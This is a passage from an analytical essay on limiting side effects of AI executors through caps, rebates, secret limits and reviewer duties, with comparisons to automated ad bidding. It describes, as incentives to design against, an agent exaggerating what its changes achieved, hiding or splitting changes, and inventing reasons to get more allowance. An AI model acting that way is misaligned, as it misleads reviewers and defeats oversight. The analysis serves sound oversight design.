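What counts as "reasonably" for an executor depends on how much score it should give up to avoid one point of deviation. In the migration, the hasty method uses 60 more points than the careful one and settles 40 more files, or about 0.67 files per point. Renaming a file that has a colon in its name settles one file per point. A manager who wants at least 0.8 files settled per point would accept the renaming and reject the hasty method.

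If the duty is stated as a fixed rate, it has the same effect as a rebate. If the executor in the worked example must avoid every unit that brings less than 6, it stops at 3 units. A rate below 4 changes nothing, because the cap already excludes the units it would rule out. Unlike a rebate, the duty leaves the judgement to a person. A reviewer can accept the payroll repair as reasonable although it settled no files, and can object to a change that used few units but put private records at risk.

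That judgement is also the weak point, because an executor that faces a reviewer has more reason to exaggerate what its changes achieved than to hide how much it changed. The reviewer therefore needs a record of the results as well as a count of points. The reviewer also has to examine jobs that stayed within the limit, since checking only breaches would turn the limit back into a plain cap.

### Keeping the allowance secret

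An executor that doesn't know its limit can't plan to reach it exactly, but it can guess. Suppose the executor thinks the cap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, and would lose F if it went over. With x units of deviation, its chance of going over is x/8, so it maximizes

100 + 12x − x² − (F/8)x.

The secret cap works as a charge of F/8 per unit. With F = 48, the charge is 6 and the executor stops at 3, whatever the real cap is. By keeping the cap secret, the manager has brought back a charge that starts at the first unit, which again gives the executor reasons to leave payroll broken and to hide small changes.

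If going over the limit only stops the run, the executor has no reason to hold back. It plans for 6 and the run stops at 4, perhaps halfway through a folder. An agent that repeats the same job could also learn the limit from where it gets stopped.

Experiments with token limits suggest that keeping a limit secret would make little difference to many present models, because they barely react to a stated one. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, announcing an enforced limit helped no more than an unrelated sentence did. *Mind the Cap* (2026) kept the real limit at 2,048 tokens and changed only the number announced to a small open model. Working directly in Thai, the model answered 63.2% of questions correctly when told it had 128 tokens and 58.1% when told it had 2,048. This was the only one of four main comparisons to show a clear effect, and stating the budget in a machine-readable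 tag had no effect in any of twelve settings. Secrecy would matter more for an agent that can plan around the limit.

### Automated bidding for advertisements

Advertising platforms widely use caps that give no reward for unspent money. An advertiser sets a budget, and software bids in an auction each time an ad space becomes available, trying to win conversions (results such as sales or sign-ups).

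In a survey by Google researchers, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe a bidder that maximizes

total value won − λ · total payments,

with total payments at most B. Here λ plays the part of the rebate. When λ is 0, the bidder places no value on leftover money. When λ is 1, each dollar saved counts as much as a dollar of value won.

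Suppose five advertising slots cost $10 each and are worth $50, $30, $15, $8 and $2 to the advertiser. With a budget of $40, a bidder with λ = 0 buys the first four, paying $10 for a slot worth $8. A bidder with λ = 1 buys three and keeps $10. With a budget of only $20, both buy the first two slots, because the rebate for unspent money is too small to outweigh the value of either slot. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that bidders with λ = 0 often reach their budget or another limit, unless spending more could gain them nothing.

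According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, the strategy aims to spend the full daily budget, and an advertiser who has been spending much less may see spending rise significantly. Meta's *Bid Strategy* recommends its uncapped bidder to advertisers who want to spend their full budget, and adds that costs can rise as the cheapest opportunities run out. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) includes an explicit step that chooses bids so that predicted spending matches the remaining budget.

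Advertisers can instead set a target for the average cost of a conversion. Meta notes that its version, the cost cap, may leave part of the budget unspent. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) proves that in its model the bidder still always uses up the average cost it is allowed, and is willing to pay at least the target for its last conversion.

A bidder with a target average price of $10 per conversion can pay well over $10 for some conversions. If prices start at zero and are spread evenly, it buys every conversion priced up to $20, since their average price is $10. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* describes a contrasting case.

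That 2026 paper defines a bidder that maximizes value minus payment. If a conversion is worth $10 to this bidder, it stops buying when the price reaches $10 and pays $5 on average. Savings early in a campaign also carry over. In *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), later purchases make up for earlier departures from the target, so a bidder that paid $8 for each of its first 50 conversions can pay $12 for each of the next 50.

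A change Google made to its ad bidding software in August 2026 shows how quickly an unused allowance can disappear. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* explains that the software tries to keep the average cost equal to the target, but some campaigns that were short of budget had been paying less than their targets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target that had been paying $5. After the change, its cost would move towards $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. The change took effect worldwide between 17 and 27 August, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*.

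The new software treats the limit on cost per conversion as a figure to hit, much as Fan and colleagues' training method does. Maximization alone doesn't explain this. A campaign that spends $1,000 a day gets 200 conversions at $5 each but only 100 at $10, so a bidder that wanted as many conversions as possible would have stayed at $5. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* gives predictability as the reason, because campaigns that beat their targets gave confusing results when advertisers changed their budgets. Google expects no direct increase in spending.

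Early figures fit the announcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that campaigns short of budget lost a 20% surplus in return on advertising spending within three weeks. The figures come from one firm, and seasonal changes in demand may explain part of the drop.

Advertisers have a sensible reason to choose bidders that ignore leftover money. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a bidder can weigh value against payments only if the advertiser can express value in money, which is often difficult. A manager who sets a cap on deviation likewise avoids saying what a point is worth in files. The comparison is limited because the platforms that run the bidders also sell the advertising space, and the bidders' design may reflect that interest.

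Google advised advertisers who liked paying $5 to set the target at $5. The same advice applies to a manager whose agent has always used about 35 of its 100 points. If the company depends on the agent using so few, the cap should be close to 35, because a new version may use 95.

### The designs compared

The table assumes an executor that maximizes its score and an honest measure of deviation, except where the executor itself can distort the record.

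| Design | Useful deviation | Pointless deviation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap that pays nothing for unused allowance | Continues to the cap, however small the gain | Possible when there is allowance to spare | Pays only when the cap binds |
| The same cap, with ties going to the least deviation | Unchanged, except that repairs the score ignores also stop | Removed | Pays only when the cap binds |
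| Cap with a rebate below the shadow price | Unchanged | Little to remove, because the cap binds | No extra motive |
| Cap with a rebate above the shadow price | Reduced, including some repairs | Removed | Pays for every unit |
| Charge from the first unit, with no cap | Reduced, but grows when shortcuts become more valuable | Removed | Pays for every unit |
| Cap with carry-over | Saved for the jobs where it gains most, and may come all at once | Discouraged if the executor cares about later jobs | Pays whenever saved units will be useful later |
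| Threshold for each step | Small changes at any time, large ones mostly late | Possible when there is allowance to spare | Pays to understate large changes or split them up |
| Release on request | Beyond the free part, only what the manager accepts | Confined to the free part | Pays to invent reasons |
| Duty to stay as low as is reasonable | Continues where a reviewer finds the gain worthwhile | Forbidden | Pays to exaggerate benefits |
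| Secret cap with a penalty for breaches | Reduced, including some repairs | Discouraged | Pays for every unit |
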